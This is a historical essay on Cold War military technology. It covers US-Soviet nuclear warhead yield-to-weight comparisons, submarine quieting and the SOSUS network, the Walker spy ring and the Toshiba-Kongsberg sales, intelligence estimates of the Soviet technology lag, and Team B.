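The W76 has five times the yield at about a twenty-ninth of the weight, so its yield-to-weight ratio is roughly 143 times better. Its weight is uncertain, however. A reader's comment on Wellerstein's article quotes a Soviet intelligence figure of only 92 kilograms, which would raise the ratio to about 1.1 kilotons per kilogram.

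This comparison shows how far American designers advanced in three decades, but it doesn't measure their lead over the Soviet Union. The ratio is also misleading for weapons of different sizes, because larger bombs yield more per kilogram. The largest Soviet bomb, Tsar Bomba, weighed 27,000 kilograms and had a maximum design yield of 100 megatons, or 3.7 kilotons per kilogram. That is six times the figure for the W76, but no submarine missile could have carried the bomb.

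It is fairer to compare Tsar Bomba with an American bomb of the same yield. In 1961 the US Atomic Energy Commission was confident that it could build a 100-megaton weapon weighing about 13,600 kilograms, half as much as Tsar Bomba. It concluded that Soviet designers had simply scaled up an ordinary hydrogen bomb. This is evidence of an American lead, but the United States never built its weapon, while Soviet designers had assembled theirs in a few months. The proposed weapon's yield-to-weight ratio, 7.35 kilotons per kilogram, was also higher than the best that American weapons had ever achieved, roughly 6.

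Wellerstein finds that all American weapons that yield between 100 kilotons and a megaton and weigh less than 1,000 kilograms date from after 1962. He leaves out the first warhead for the Polaris submarine missile, probably because he plots each weapon at its highest listed yield. That warhead entered service in 1960, weighed some 330 kilograms and yielded about 600 kilotons. France reached the same range of yields and weights in the 1970s, about a decade after the United States, with a much smaller programme and apparently with American help.

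The public record cannot establish an American lead in warhead safety, because the Soviet Union published little about its safety features and relied heavily on keeping warheads under separate guard. American laboratories added code locks from the early 1960s to prevent unauthorized use, and later adopted explosives that were less likely to go off in a fire or a crash. But a safety mechanism in the Polaris warhead was so unreliable that many of the warheads might have failed to explode. The safer explosives were also heavier, and in 1990 a panel of physicists advising Congress criticized the Navy for not using them in its newest Trident warhead.

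### Better designers or smaller missiles

A country with powerful rockets has less reason to make its warheads light. By the 1980s the largest Soviet missiles could lift more than twice as much as any American one. Critics of the idea that America led in warhead design can fairly argue that Soviet designers solved an easier problem because their missiles didn't require them to solve the harder one.

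The Soviet Union originally built large rockets to carry heavy warheads, but once it had the rockets, lighter warheads were less urgent. In 1954 Soviet engineers designed the R-7, the first intercontinental missile, to lift more than five tonnes because they expected a heavy hydrogen bomb. American planners expected lighter bombs and designed the Atlas missile to carry about a tonne and a half.

In the 1991 START arms control treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union declared how much weight each missile could carry. This weight, called *throw-weight*, includes the warheads, the platform that releases them, and any decoys. The yields below are public estimates, and those for Soviet warheads are especially rough.

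| Missile | In service | Throw-weight | Warheads | Estimated yield of each | Kilotons per kg of throw-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trident I (US, submarine) | 1979 | 1,500 kg | 8 | 100 kt | 0.53 |
| SS-N-20 (Soviet, submarine) | 1983 | 2,550 kg | 10 | 100–200 kt | 0.39–0.78 |
| Peacekeeper (US, land) | 1986 | 3,950 kg | 10 | 300 kt | 0.76 |
| SS-18, last version (Soviet, land) | 1988 | 8,800 kg | 10 | 550–800 kt | 0.63–0.91 |
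| Trident II with W88 warheads (US, submarine) | 1990 | 2,800 kg | 8 | 475 kt | 1.36 |

The first four missiles show no clear American advantage. Larger warheads should have better ratios, so if the designers were equally good, the SS-18 should have comfortably beaten the Peacekeeper. It may only have matched the Peacekeeper, which suggests some American edge. The W88, later the subject of an espionage dispute with China, is clearer evidence of an American lead. With it, Trident II delivered at least 50% more yield per kilogram than the SS-18, even though its warheads were smaller.

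The SS-N-20 weighed about 90 tonnes and the Trident I about 33, for a broadly similar range. The Soviet missile was 2.7 times as heavy but carried only 1.7 times the payload, so much of the extra weight came from the rocket rather than the warheads.

Soviet designers also moved fairly quickly when they wanted to put several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a different target. The United States put such a missile into service on land in 1970 and at sea in 1971. The Soviet Union did so on land around 1975 and at sea in 1978. These gaps depend on guidance and rocketry as well as on small warheads. They fit an American lead of several years in a technology that the Soviet Union was able to master, and Soviet designers narrowed that lead when they had a reason to.

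### What the advantage was worth

The lead mattered most on submarines, where space is tight. Light warheads let the Navy fit a useful missile into a hull of reasonable size, and later let each missile threaten several targets. Accurate guidance made small warheads more useful, because a missile that lands close to a buried silo can destroy it with a few hundred kilotons, while an inaccurate one needs several megatons. Together, small warheads and good guidance let planners target many more of an opponent's missiles.

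In the 1950s the size of the stockpile probably mattered more than the quality of each bomb. A study by the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov, cited by Holloway, concluded that the 1,000 or so American atomic bombs of 1953 would not have won a war against the Soviet Union. By 1957 the United States had perhaps 5,000 weapons, including hydrogen bombs, and the study concluded that these could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert. The Soviet stockpile was about a tenth of the American one for most of the decade. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet leaders decided to match the American numbers, and by the mid-1980s they had about 40,000 of the world's roughly 70,000 warheads.

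Neither the monopoly nor the later design lead gave the United States much control over Soviet behaviour. Stalin began the Berlin blockade in 1948, when he had no bomb, because he thought giving way would invite more pressure. The Soviet Union also didn't need efficient warheads to deter an attack, since a heavy bomb destroys a city as thoroughly as a light one. In December 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his generals that 300 megatons would devastate Western Europe, and that even victory could be a catastrophe.

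## How American submarines stayed quieter than Soviet ones until the 1980s

American nuclear submarines were much quieter than Soviet ones from about 1960 to 1980. *The Third Battle* (Cote, 2000) calls this period the US Navy's "happy time". An American submarine could then follow a Soviet one for weeks without the Soviet crew noticing. In 1978, for example, one trailed a Soviet missile submarine in the Atlantic. By the mid-1980s, the newest Soviet submarines were nearly as quiet as American ones.

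### Where the noise comes from

Navies search for submarines mainly with sonar, because sound travels a long way through seawater, which absorbs radar waves within a very short distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, but the pulse also alerts the target to the search. Passive sonar only listens, so it depends on the noise the target makes.

Much of a submarine's noise comes from machinery. The coolant pumps of early naval reactors ran whenever the reactor was supplying power, and gears had to slow the turbines' rotation to a speed that suited the propeller. Vibration from this machinery passes through the mountings into the hull and then into the water, where it produces steady tones at particular frequencies.

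The propeller makes noise in two ways. When a blade moves fast, the pressure on one side can fall so low that the water forms bubbles, which collapse loudly. Engineers call this cavitation. Even without cavitation, the blades produce a low tone as they turn, at 14 hertz for a seven-bladed propeller turning twice a second. Water flowing over the hull also makes a hiss, spread over many frequencies, that gets louder with speed.

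To quiet the machinery, builders mount it on a platform, or raft, that rests on flexible supports, so less vibration reaches the hull. Rubber coatings on the hull damp vibration and absorb an enemy's sonar pulses. A large propeller can turn slowly enough to avoid cavitation. Swept-back, accurately cut blades weaken the low tone.

A quiet submarine needs well-made parts as well as a good design, because one badly made pump can make it noisy. USS Gurnard, the first Sturgeon-class submarine built at the Mare Island yard in California, was surprisingly noisy. Engineers found nothing wrong with the design. The noise came from many small imperfections in contractors' equipment that the yard had not checked well enough. The Navy responded with strict and expensive quality control. It also gave up speed for quietness, making each new class from the late 1950s to the Sturgeons of 1967 several knots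 slower than the one before.

### The passive sonar equation

A passive sonar detects a submarine if the sound that reaches it stands out far enough from the background noise. Engineers write this condition in decibels, so that they can add and subtract the quantities:

$$SL - TL - (NL - AG) \geq DT$$

- $SL$, the source level, is the submarine's radiated noise, measured as if from one metre away.
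- $TL$, the transmission loss, is how much the sound weakens on its way to the listener.
- $NL$ is the level of background noise.
- $AG$, the array gain, is how much of that noise the sonar rejects by listening in one direction with many hydrophones (underwater microphones).
- $DT$, the detection threshold, is the margin the operator needs to be confident that the sound is real.

In the simplest case sound spreads evenly in all directions, over the surface of a growing sphere. The transmission loss at a distance of $R$ metres is then

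$$TL = 20 \log_{10} R$$

The figures below are invented, and they follow one submarine before and after its builders cut its noise by 20 decibels.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Source level | 140 dB | 120 dB |
| Background noise | 60 dB | 60 dB |
| Array gain | 25 dB | 25 dB |
| Detection threshold | 5 dB | 5 dB |
| Largest transmission loss that still allows detection | 100 dB | 80 dB |
| Detection range | 100 km | 10 km |

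Quieting a submarine by 20 decibels cuts its acoustic power a hundredfold and its detection range tenfold. A stealth aircraft needs a 10,000-fold cut in radar cross-section for the same reduction in range, because a radar pulse has to travel to the aircraft and back, while a submarine's noise travels only one way.

Detection range also determines how many listeners a navy needs. Submarines guarding a strait can be spaced at twice their detection range. In the example, two submarines could cover a 400-kilometre gap against the noisy boat, but it would take 20 against the quiet one.

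In a real ocean, the speed of sound changes with depth, and sound tends to bend back towards the depth where it travels slowest. The layer around that depth, called the deep sound channel, can carry low-frequency sound across an ocean. Sound in the channel spreads out sideways but hardly at all up or down, so it weakens more slowly than in the example. This helps listeners hear loud submarines from farther away, but it also makes long-range listening very sensitive to quieting. If the loss grows as $10 \log_{10} R$, a 20-decibel cut in a submarine's noise reduces the range at which it can be heard a hundredfold.

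### SOSUS and the years of advantage

The US Navy built its listening network around the deep sound channel. The Sound Surveillance System, or SOSUS, consisted of hydrophones on seabed cables that carried their signals to stations ashore. Western Electric installed the first test array in the Bahamas in 1951. By 1958 arrays covered both coasts of the United States and Hawaii. The network had 22 installations in 1974, and unclassified descriptions from 1981 listed 36.

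The original arrays had 40 hydrophones along 1,000 feet of cable, far more than a submarine could carry on its bow. The stations ashore also separated the sound into narrow frequency bands. A pump that turns at constant speed produces a tone at one frequency, while the noise of the sea covers a wide range. Narrowing the band from 100 hertz to 1 hertz therefore reduces the background noise by about 20 decibels without weakening the tone.

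In 1961 underwater listening arrays on the American east coast tracked the USS George Washington, one of the Navy's own missile submarines, all the way to Britain. In July 1962 an array off Barbados detected a Soviet nuclear submarine as it passed between Greenland and the United Kingdom. The Soviet Union deployed 55 of these first-generation nuclear submarines between 1958 and 1968. They all had two reactors, two fast-turning propellers and a double hull, which together made them easy to hear.

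A SOSUS detection usually gave only an area to search, sometimes a very large one, and the aircraft and submarines that searched it often found merchant ships or marine life. Five Soviet submarines sailed for the Caribbean in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, and the Navy did not detect them until they met the ships enforcing the American quarantine.

The United States had no head start in quiet nuclear submarines, since its first nuclear submarine, USS Nautilus, was loud. The Navy built its first quiet class, led by USS Thresher, around 1960. According to Cote, competition within the Navy was the decisive influence. Engineers working on SOSUS, the Navy's underwater listening network, tried to detect American submarines, while submarine designers tried to evade it. The network picked up faults such as a propeller tone during Thresher's early trials.

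Robert Morse, the Navy's assistant secretary for research, explained the approach to Congress in February 1965. He said the Navy had looked at every piece of machinery, how it was mounted and how it connected to the outside. When a member asked whether the Soviet Union could do the same, he said it could, because there were "no secrets or no real magic in the technology".

American officials expected the Soviet Union to quiet its submarines soon too, but it did not do so for more than a decade. Its second-generation nuclear submarines, which entered service from 1968, were still easy to hear, and by some measures the American advantage had grown by the early 1970s. Navy experts predicted that a new Delta-class missile submarine, which went to sea in 1976, would be much quieter. It wasn't, and one official later told Congress that the experts had "lost a lot of credibility".

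### The Victor III and the Akula

The Victor III, an attack submarine that entered service in 1978, was the first Soviet nuclear submarine whose quietness surprised the U.S. Navy. The Navy did not fully appreciate the improvement until 1981. Cote infers that the Victor III was probably the first Soviet class with rafts and the other advanced quieting techniques that the United States had introduced with Thresher about 18 years earlier.

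The Victor III still made very low-frequency noise, including tones from its propeller, that long arrays of hydrophones towed behind ships and submarines could detect. Admiral James Watkins, the head of the U.S. Navy, told the Senate in 1984 that these arrays had been effective against the Victor III "every time".

The Akula, another attack submarine, followed in the mid-1980s and largely removed that weakness. It could evade SOSUS, and American ships and aircraft had great difficulty tracking it. One retired captain told Cote that sometimes "the entire Navy had to deploy" to keep track of a single submarine. The Navy went back to using ships, helicopters, aircraft and submarines together in a single hunt, which it had largely stopped doing in the 1960s.

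Cote describes the Akula as close or equal in noise to the Sturgeons and early Los Angeles-class boats, but louder than the latest Los Angeles boats. The first Sturgeon dates from 1967 and the first Los Angeles from 1976, so the best Soviet submarines of 1985 were 9 to 18 years behind. In practice, the two navies were still near parity, because most American submarines at the time were Sturgeons or early Los Angeles boats.

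Most Soviet submarines were older and louder than the Akula. Cote wrote in 2000 that Soviet missile submarines had still not become as quiet as the best attack submarines. Much of the public evidence comes from admirals who were asking Congress to pay for a new, quieter class, the Seawolf, and so had reason to stress how good Soviet submarines had become. But the Navy's change of tactics is hard to explain if the Akula was not quiet.

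### The Walker spy ring

In late 1967 John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer who worked in communications, went to the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to sell the keys to the Navy's cipher machines. The keys allowed the Soviet Union to read American naval messages. Walker retired from the Navy in 1976 but kept supplying material through three recruits: Jerry Whitworth, a Navy communications specialist; Walker's brother Arthur, who worked for a defence contractor; and Walker's son Michael, a sailor. The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985 after a tip from his former wife, and he received a life sentence. Cote writes that the Navy broke the ring in 1981, but this must be a mistake, since the newspaper report he cites dates from June 1985.

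According to Cote, Walker's information showed Soviet leaders how vulnerable their missile submarines were. He thinks this explains why the Soviet Navy began in the late 1970s to keep those submarines close to home and guard them with its best attack submarines, a change that puzzled American analysts at the time. This was possible because new missiles with a range of about 4,000 miles let the submarines hit American targets without passing the SOSUS barriers.

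Popular accounts go much further in crediting espionage. The National Interest's *Victor III* (2024) says the Soviet Union built the submarine with the US Navy's "help", having turned to espionage instead of innovation. A companion article, *Russia's Victor III*, reports that some naval circles called the class "Walker submarines" and describes the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair as a second great boon to Soviet designers.

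### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sales

A submarine propeller has blades that curve in three dimensions, and small errors in their shape make noise. A milling machine can cut the blades more accurately if a computer controls the cutter's position and tilt along several axes at once. The United States and its allies restricted sales to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which banned the export of machine tools with three or more independent axes.

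The Soviet Union tried to buy such machines in the mid-1970s from Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba. The firm refused, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*. The Soviets next approached the firm in 1980, according to the Christian Science Monitor, and this time it agreed. Lawyers hired by Toshiba later found that the subsidiary's top management had authorized the sales.

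King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes two sales. In April 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four nine-axis milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed over 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. The firm told the Japanese government that they were a simpler two-axis model for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, supplied the computer controls and software and told the Norwegian government that they were for less sophisticated machinery. In April 1983 Toshiba Machine sold four five-axis machines for $10.7 million, disguising them as drilling machines.

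Two of the nine-axis machines were running at the Baltic factory in Leningrad by December 1983, and all the five-axis ones were running by late 1984. American intelligence learned of the sales in 1986, according to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's account. Accounts differ on the source. In one version, an employee of the small Japanese trading company that had arranged the introduction tried to blackmail his colleagues and then informed COCOM. In another, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and combined this with other evidence.

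Japan denied the American allegations until mid-1987, when it admitted the violation. It banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. The heads of Toshiba Machine and its parent company were among those who resigned or lost their positions. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. In August 1988 Congress passed sanctions against both firms.

Estimates of the harm to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, too wide a range to be very useful. Critics also alleged that the sales had made Soviet submarines twenty times quieter. If that referred to acoustic power, the reduction was 13 decibels, which would cut the detection range to less than a quarter of what it had been, assuming spherical spreading. But officials had reasons to emphasize the damage. The CIA officer recalled that many people in the Defense Department used and leaked the agency's findings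 to argue for sharply higher spending on submarines.

### Whether spying and machine tools closed the gap

The order of events rules out the simplest version of the popular story.

| Date | Soviet submarines | Spying and machine tools |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1967 | | Walker begins selling secrets |
| 1976 | New Delta is still loud | |
| 1978 | First Victor III enters service | |
| April 1981 | | Toshiba Machine agrees the first sale |
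| December 1983 | | First two machines are running |
| 1984 | First Akula is launched | The five-axis machines are in operation |
| May 1985 | | The FBI arrests Walker |

The Victor III entered service three years before the first contract with Toshiba Machine and more than five years before the factory had any of the machines running. Watkins's testimony also suggests that those machines don't explain the quieting that had surprised the Navy. If the propeller still made the Victor III detectable in 1984, that quieting must have been mostly in the submarine's own machinery.

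Toshiba Machine may not have been the first supplier. Norwegian investigators also suspected firms they named in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain of supplying milling equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Toshiba claimed that the Soviet Union already had French equipment, as the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reported. Toshiba had an interest in saying so, but if the claim was true, Western tools could have reached Soviet factories before 1981. Toshiba Machine's equipment therefore arrived too late to explain the Victor III, but the submarine's builders could still have had other foreign tools.

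The evidence that Toshiba's machines mattered is stronger for the Akula. Cote says the machines enabled the Soviet Union to make swept-back propellers that reduce the low tones, and the Akula no longer had the prominent tones of earlier submarines. The machines could have arrived just in time for the first Akula, and they arrived well before the later ones. But they can't explain the whole improvement, because a better propeller doesn't reduce the noise of pumps and generators.

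Walker's dates fit better, since a design begun soon after 1967 could well have entered service around 1978. But the Soviet Union would mainly have learned from the cipher keys and naval messages that the US Navy was tracking its submarines, and roughly how well. That may well have convinced Soviet leaders that quieting was worth the money, though a shipyard would not have learned from it how to build a raft or check a pump. Morse had in any case described the American method in a congressional hearing almost three years before Walker offered his services.

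The National Academies' *Tactical Oceanography Symposium*, a report from the last years of the Soviet Union, supports this reading. It states that once the Soviets recognized why American submarine hunting worked so well, they applied "straightforward, but costly, engineering techniques" to design and construction. Russian naval engineers later estimated that quieting accounted for about 5 per cent of an attack submarine's price in the 1960s, 10 per cent in the 1980s and 20 per cent in the 1990s.

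The Soviet Navy had been studying submarine noise since the 1940s and knew the theory, but for years it could not get industry to build submarines as quiet as it wanted. The shipyards belonged to powerful ministries and resisted the Navy's noise limits as unrealistic. Soviet planners also valued speed and diving depth highly. The gap narrowed after the government made quieter missile submarines a national objective and the Navy began each design by setting noise targets. Espionage and foreign machinery probably saved some time, but nobody has published the before-and-after noise measurements that would show how much.

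### Russian and Chinese submarines today, and AI-assisted sensing

Navies still classify their noise measurements, so the public evidence on current submarines is mostly rankings and officers' remarks. In 2009 the US Office of Naval Intelligence published a chart that ranked China's Type 093 attack submarine as noisier than the Victor III, a Soviet class about thirty years older. China has since built improved versions of the Type 093. Christopher Carlson and Howard Wang, writing for the US Naval War College in 2023, argued that China's next attack submarine, the Type 095, could approach the quietness of an improved Akula. If so, China would reach a late Cold War Soviet standard about four decades after the Soviets did. Their estimate is based on published Chinese research rather than recordings at sea.

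Russia is closer to the United States in submarine quieting. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then responsible for the defence of North America, told Congress that Russia had designed its newer Severodvinsk class to approach within cruise-missile range of American coasts undetected. He was describing the submarines' purpose, so his testimony doesn't establish how often they succeed.

Better sensors could matter more than quieter boats, although in 1986 Admiral Kinnard McKee, the head of the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, predicted that eventually "nobody will be able to find a submarine with anything". *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 sensing would have made a century of progress at the old pace, before the last of America's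 twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines had made its first deployment. The scenario is not a forecast, and the paper offers no evidence that sensing is speeding up in this way.

The sonar equation shows roughly how hard such progress would be. To recover the tenfold loss of range in the earlier example, a listener would have to gain 20 decibels. An ideal array gains 10 decibels for each tenfold increase in the number of hydrophones, so it would need a hundred times as many. Software that detects fainter patterns could lower the detection threshold without more hydrophones, but AI could also help submarine designers find and remove the tones that such software detects.

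## How far behind American intelligence judged Soviet weapons to be

In the mid-1980s the Pentagon judged that the United States led the Soviet Union in at least 14 of the 20 technologies it considered most important for future weapons. Stealth was therefore one of many American leads. The gap was smaller in weapons already in service, and the Pentagon rated the two sides' land weapons roughly equal. Intelligence agencies also estimated how many years the Soviet Union was behind, but some of their forecasts were badly wrong.

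### The Pentagon's annual tables

The Pentagon sent these comparisons to Congress with its yearly request for research money. One table covered 20 basic technologies that were ready for use and could greatly change military power within 10 to 20 years. Another covered weapons that were in service or within a year of entering service. Each entry was rated "United States superior", "equal" or "Soviet Union superior", and an arrow marked any rating that was changing significantly.

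In March 1985 the Department of Defense (1985) told Congress that the United States led in most basic technologies. It singled out computers and software, sensors, signal processing, telecommunications and automated production. The Christian Science Monitor's *East-West ‘battle of the drawing boards’* reported the next year's ratings. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says* summarized the 1988 *Soviet Military Power*, a separate Pentagon annual. Air & Space Forces Magazine printed a late version of the weapons table in January 1991.

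| Year | Basic technologies | Weapons in service |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | US ahead in most | US ahead in air, naval and command systems; roughly equal in strategic and land forces |
| 1986 | US ahead in 14, equal in 6 | US ahead in strategic, air, naval and communications systems; roughly equal in land forces |
| 1988 | – | Soviet Union equal or ahead in tanks, artillery, air defence and missile defence |
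| 1991 | – | US ahead in most, but several ratings moving in the Soviet Union's favour |

The rating for strategic forces changed from equality to American superiority in a single year. The Peacekeeper missile entered service in 1986, so the newer table could include it, but the change may also reflect how the raters judged a close case. They reached each rating by consensus and considered only the level of technology, not numbers, training or tactics.

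A list attached to the CIA's *Two Variants of Unclassified Comparison of Soviet Union and the US* (1986) gives the United States 15 leads instead of 14. They include stealth and submarine detection but not nuclear warheads, so whoever compiled the list thought the Soviet Union at least equal in warheads. That fits the missile comparison, in which American warheads had no clear advantage before the W88. Submarine quieting is not on the list, although the Monitor reported that Soviet attack submarines were approaching technical parity.

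Intelligence analysts believed that the Soviet Union led in chemical weapons and in some kinds of short-wavelength radar. John Collins, a defence specialist at the Library of Congress, rated its scientists highly in explosives, oceanography and controlled fusion, according to CNN Money (1985).

### Lags in years and how analysts dated them

A rating of "superior" could mean a lead of one year or of fifteen. Estimates in years come from the intelligence agencies, which set out their joint view of Soviet military technology in a secret National Intelligence Estimate in late 1983. That estimate survives with the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* (1984). The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) covers computers in more detail.

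| Technology | Estimated Soviet lag | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Military technology overall | about 5 years | 1983 |
| Microelectronics | 3–5 years, down from 10–12 in the mid-1970s | 1983 |
| Software | 10 years | 1983 |
| Computer peripherals, such as disk drives | 15 years | 1983 |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years | 1985 |
| Semiconductor memory | 3–5 years | 1985 |
| Supercomputers | at least 9 years | 1985 |

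The summary of the 1983 estimate gives no such figures for finished aircraft, submarines or missiles. A weapon combines many technologies, and its designers may be ahead in one and behind in another.

Analysts had limited evidence for these numbers. Smith writes in *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology* that the CIA relied mainly on technical intelligence because the Soviet Union was closed to ordinary observers. For the 1983 estimate, the agencies consulted American specialists on microelectronics, computing, guidance and navigation, and lasers. Intelligence analysts supplied the other ratings themselves and had to infer some of them.

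The CIA measured the Soviet lag in computers by comparing when each country first delivered an equivalent civilian product. The Soviet K1804 microprocessor appeared six years after the American chip it was modelled on. First deliveries are easy to date, but comparing them ignores how much each country produced. Firms outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller. It thought that accounting for volume and quality would add at least several years to the Soviet lag.

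The Soviet Union bought a complete factory from a Japanese firm to make plated-wire memory, which stores data on magnetically coated wires. The firm handed it over in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, in December 1976. The factory could in theory produce 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it produced fewer than eight million, under 5 per cent of its capacity. The CIA blamed poor Soviet metals rather than the Japanese equipment. According to the 1983 estimate, production problems were also disrupting Soviet weapons programmes, including the T-72 tank, the Backfire bomber and the Typhoon missile submarine.

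A lag in technology can also overstate the lag in weapons. The agencies estimated that Soviet designers put computer technology into deployed systems six years faster, on average, than Americans did. If an American chip were ready in 1970 and took twelve years to reach a weapon, that weapon would appear in 1982. If the equivalent Soviet chip were ready in 1978 and took six years, its weapon would appear in 1984. The chips would be eight years apart, but the weapons two. Soviet designers were faster partly because they updated weapons often, making small changes each time.

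### The forecast of a Soviet bomb in 1953

American analysts predicted that the first Soviet atomic bomb would come almost four years later than it did. In October 1946 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953, according to Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005). By July 1948 analysts had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date, and the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* called mid-1950 the earliest date that was even "remotely possible". Analysts repeated the 1953 date five days before the Soviet test of August 1949. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* reports that they repeated it after the test too, three days before President Truman announced the test.

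Analysts underestimated the Soviet nuclear programme mainly because they underestimated its uranium supply. They relied on pre-war geological surveys, which led them to conclude that Soviet reserves were too small for a large programme. They kept this estimate despite a report from a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced three to five tons of such calcium a year. It was used to extract uranium metal from ore, and 30 tons a month was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month.

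Their other method was to assume the Soviet project would move at the American pace. In June 1947 they thought the Soviet Union had at best a small experimental reactor, like the one the United States had started in December 1942. The American project had taken two years and seven months to get from that reactor to a test. Adding the same interval to June 1947 gives January 1950, which they called the "absolute lower limit".

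Steury concludes that American experience was a poor guide to the Soviet timetable, but the American interval of two years and seven months from first reactor to first test was quite close. The first Soviet reactor started in December 1946, so the same interval would have put the Soviet test in July 1949, a month before it took place. The projects differed in so many ways that the match may be luck. But it suggests that the analysts' error was less about the pace of the work than about how much of it the Soviet Union had already done.

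### Quiet submarines and Team B

American officials expected the Soviet Union to build quiet submarines more than a decade earlier than it did, and the Navy was then slow to recognize how quiet the Victor III was. By late 1983 the intelligence agencies were more accurate. They judged that the Soviet Union already had the technology to make its missile submarines quieter, and the first Akula was launched the following year.

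American experts also disagreed about whether the Soviet Union could find American submarines. In 1976 a group of outside experts, known as Team B, reviewed the evidence behind the government's annual estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. The estimate expressed strong doubt that Soviet anti-submarine forces would make much progress. Team B's report, which the CIA later declassified, called that doubt technically "challengeable" and warned of profound consequences if it was wrong.

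Much of the worry was about non-acoustic detection, which means finding a submarine by something other than sound, such as its wake. Team B could point to Soviet research but not to a working long-range system. It found that absence hard to understand and, instead of counting it as evidence against the threat, suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed such a system.

Team B reasoned this way because of how it saw its task. It wrote in its introduction, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), that it studied what the Soviet leaders were striving for "without trying to assess their chances of success". Soviet aims were a legitimate subject, but a government can want a weapon for decades without being able to build it.

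Team B had a fair complaint about its opponents. In the mid-1960s, official analysts had judged that the Soviet Union did not aim to match the United States in long-range missiles, and a very large build-up followed. Those analysts had also relied on a belief about Soviet intentions, but Team B replaced it with the more alarming belief that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. Later interviews with Soviet officials cast doubt on that. Military Online's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) describes a 1968 Soviet defence ministry study that found Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first.

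The original estimate held up better on submarines. In a 1974 report, American intelligence had judged that non-acoustic methods of detecting them were unlikely to work at long range, according to GeoGarage (2017). The Soviet Navy did fit its attack submarines with a wake detector, so Team B was right that the research was serious. But in 1983 the intelligence agencies still thought the Soviets were unlikely to have a system that could find missile submarines in the open ocean, even in the 1990s. No public evidence has since appeared that such a system existed. The Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed the procedures used in the Team B episode but declined to judge which side's estimates were correct.

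### Threat estimates and the defence budget

The Pentagon's tables of 1985 accompanied a request for $146 billion for research and weapons. The Pentagon usually reported that the American lead was shrinking, which suited such a request best. A table showing the United States comfortably ahead would have weakened the case for the money, and one showing it far behind would have raised awkward questions about earlier spending. "It's such an old story," Harold Brown, a former defence secretary, told the Los Angeles Times, saying that each edition of *Soviet Military Power* found a different Soviet challenge to highlight.

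In 1953, before the Pentagon produced its tables, the CIA predicted that the Soviet bloc would reduce its economic and technological inferiority over the next 10 to 15 years, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported from newly declassified files. In 1983, US intelligence agencies found that the Soviet Union had narrowed the gap in nearly all key technologies. The chairman of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, said in 1988 that the gap had narrowed significantly and in some cases disappeared, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Red vs. Blue*.

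If the gap had only narrowed for 35 years, it should have been very small by then. Officials may have exaggerated, or the Soviet Union may have kept closing old gaps while American laboratories opened new ones, and both explanations are probably partly right. Stealth, for example, would hardly have figured in a 1970 comparison, because the programme began only in 1974.

The pressure for money can't explain every error. The 1949 forecast made the Soviet Union look weaker than it was. In 1985, in the same month as the Pentagon's warnings to Congress, the CIA's computer analysts wrote in a secret report that they expected the Soviet Union to fall further behind for the rest of the decade.

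### What a lag reveals about how long a lead will last

A rival that is five years behind can take longer than five years to catch up, because the leader keeps advancing. If the Soviet Union was 10 to 12 years behind in microelectronics in 1975, it was at the American level of 1963 to 1965. If it was three to five years behind in 1983, it had reached the American level of 1978 to 1980. On those estimates, it covered 13 to 17 years of American progress in eight years, up to twice the American speed.

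At that rate the gap would have closed before 1990. But the Soviets made much of the gain by buying, copying and stealing Western technology, and copying gets a country only as far as the products it can obtain. A lag can therefore shrink quickly and then stop shrinking. The CIA, for example, forecast that the computer gap would grow.

The estimates also give little evidence of why the Soviet Union lagged. The agencies expected it to answer stealth with better radar and infrared sensors, so an American lead in stealth aircraft could partly reflect different Soviet priorities. Computers are a clearer case because the Soviet government badly wanted them. It ran a national programme to acquire Western technology and copied American chips, yet the CIA still judged it to be three to ten years or more behind in every major category. American firms sold many of those computers openly to civilian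 customers, so a long lead over a determined rival didn't require a secret product or a single government buyer.

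## What secrecy protected and what leaked

A government can keep four things secret about a weapon: that the project exists, that the weapon is possible, how it works, and how well it performs. A rival that doesn't know about the project has no reason to respond to it, and one that doubts the weapon is possible may not want to pay for its own. A rival that doesn't know how the weapon works has to repeat the research, and without knowing how well it performs, can't tell what defence would be good enough.

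### Compartments and the Atomic Energy Act

General Groves divided the Manhattan Project into compartments so that workers learned only what their jobs required. Most of the more than 100,000 people it employed did not know they were helping to build a bomb. According to Westwick, the project's leaders also used secrecy to stop Congress and other government agencies from interfering.

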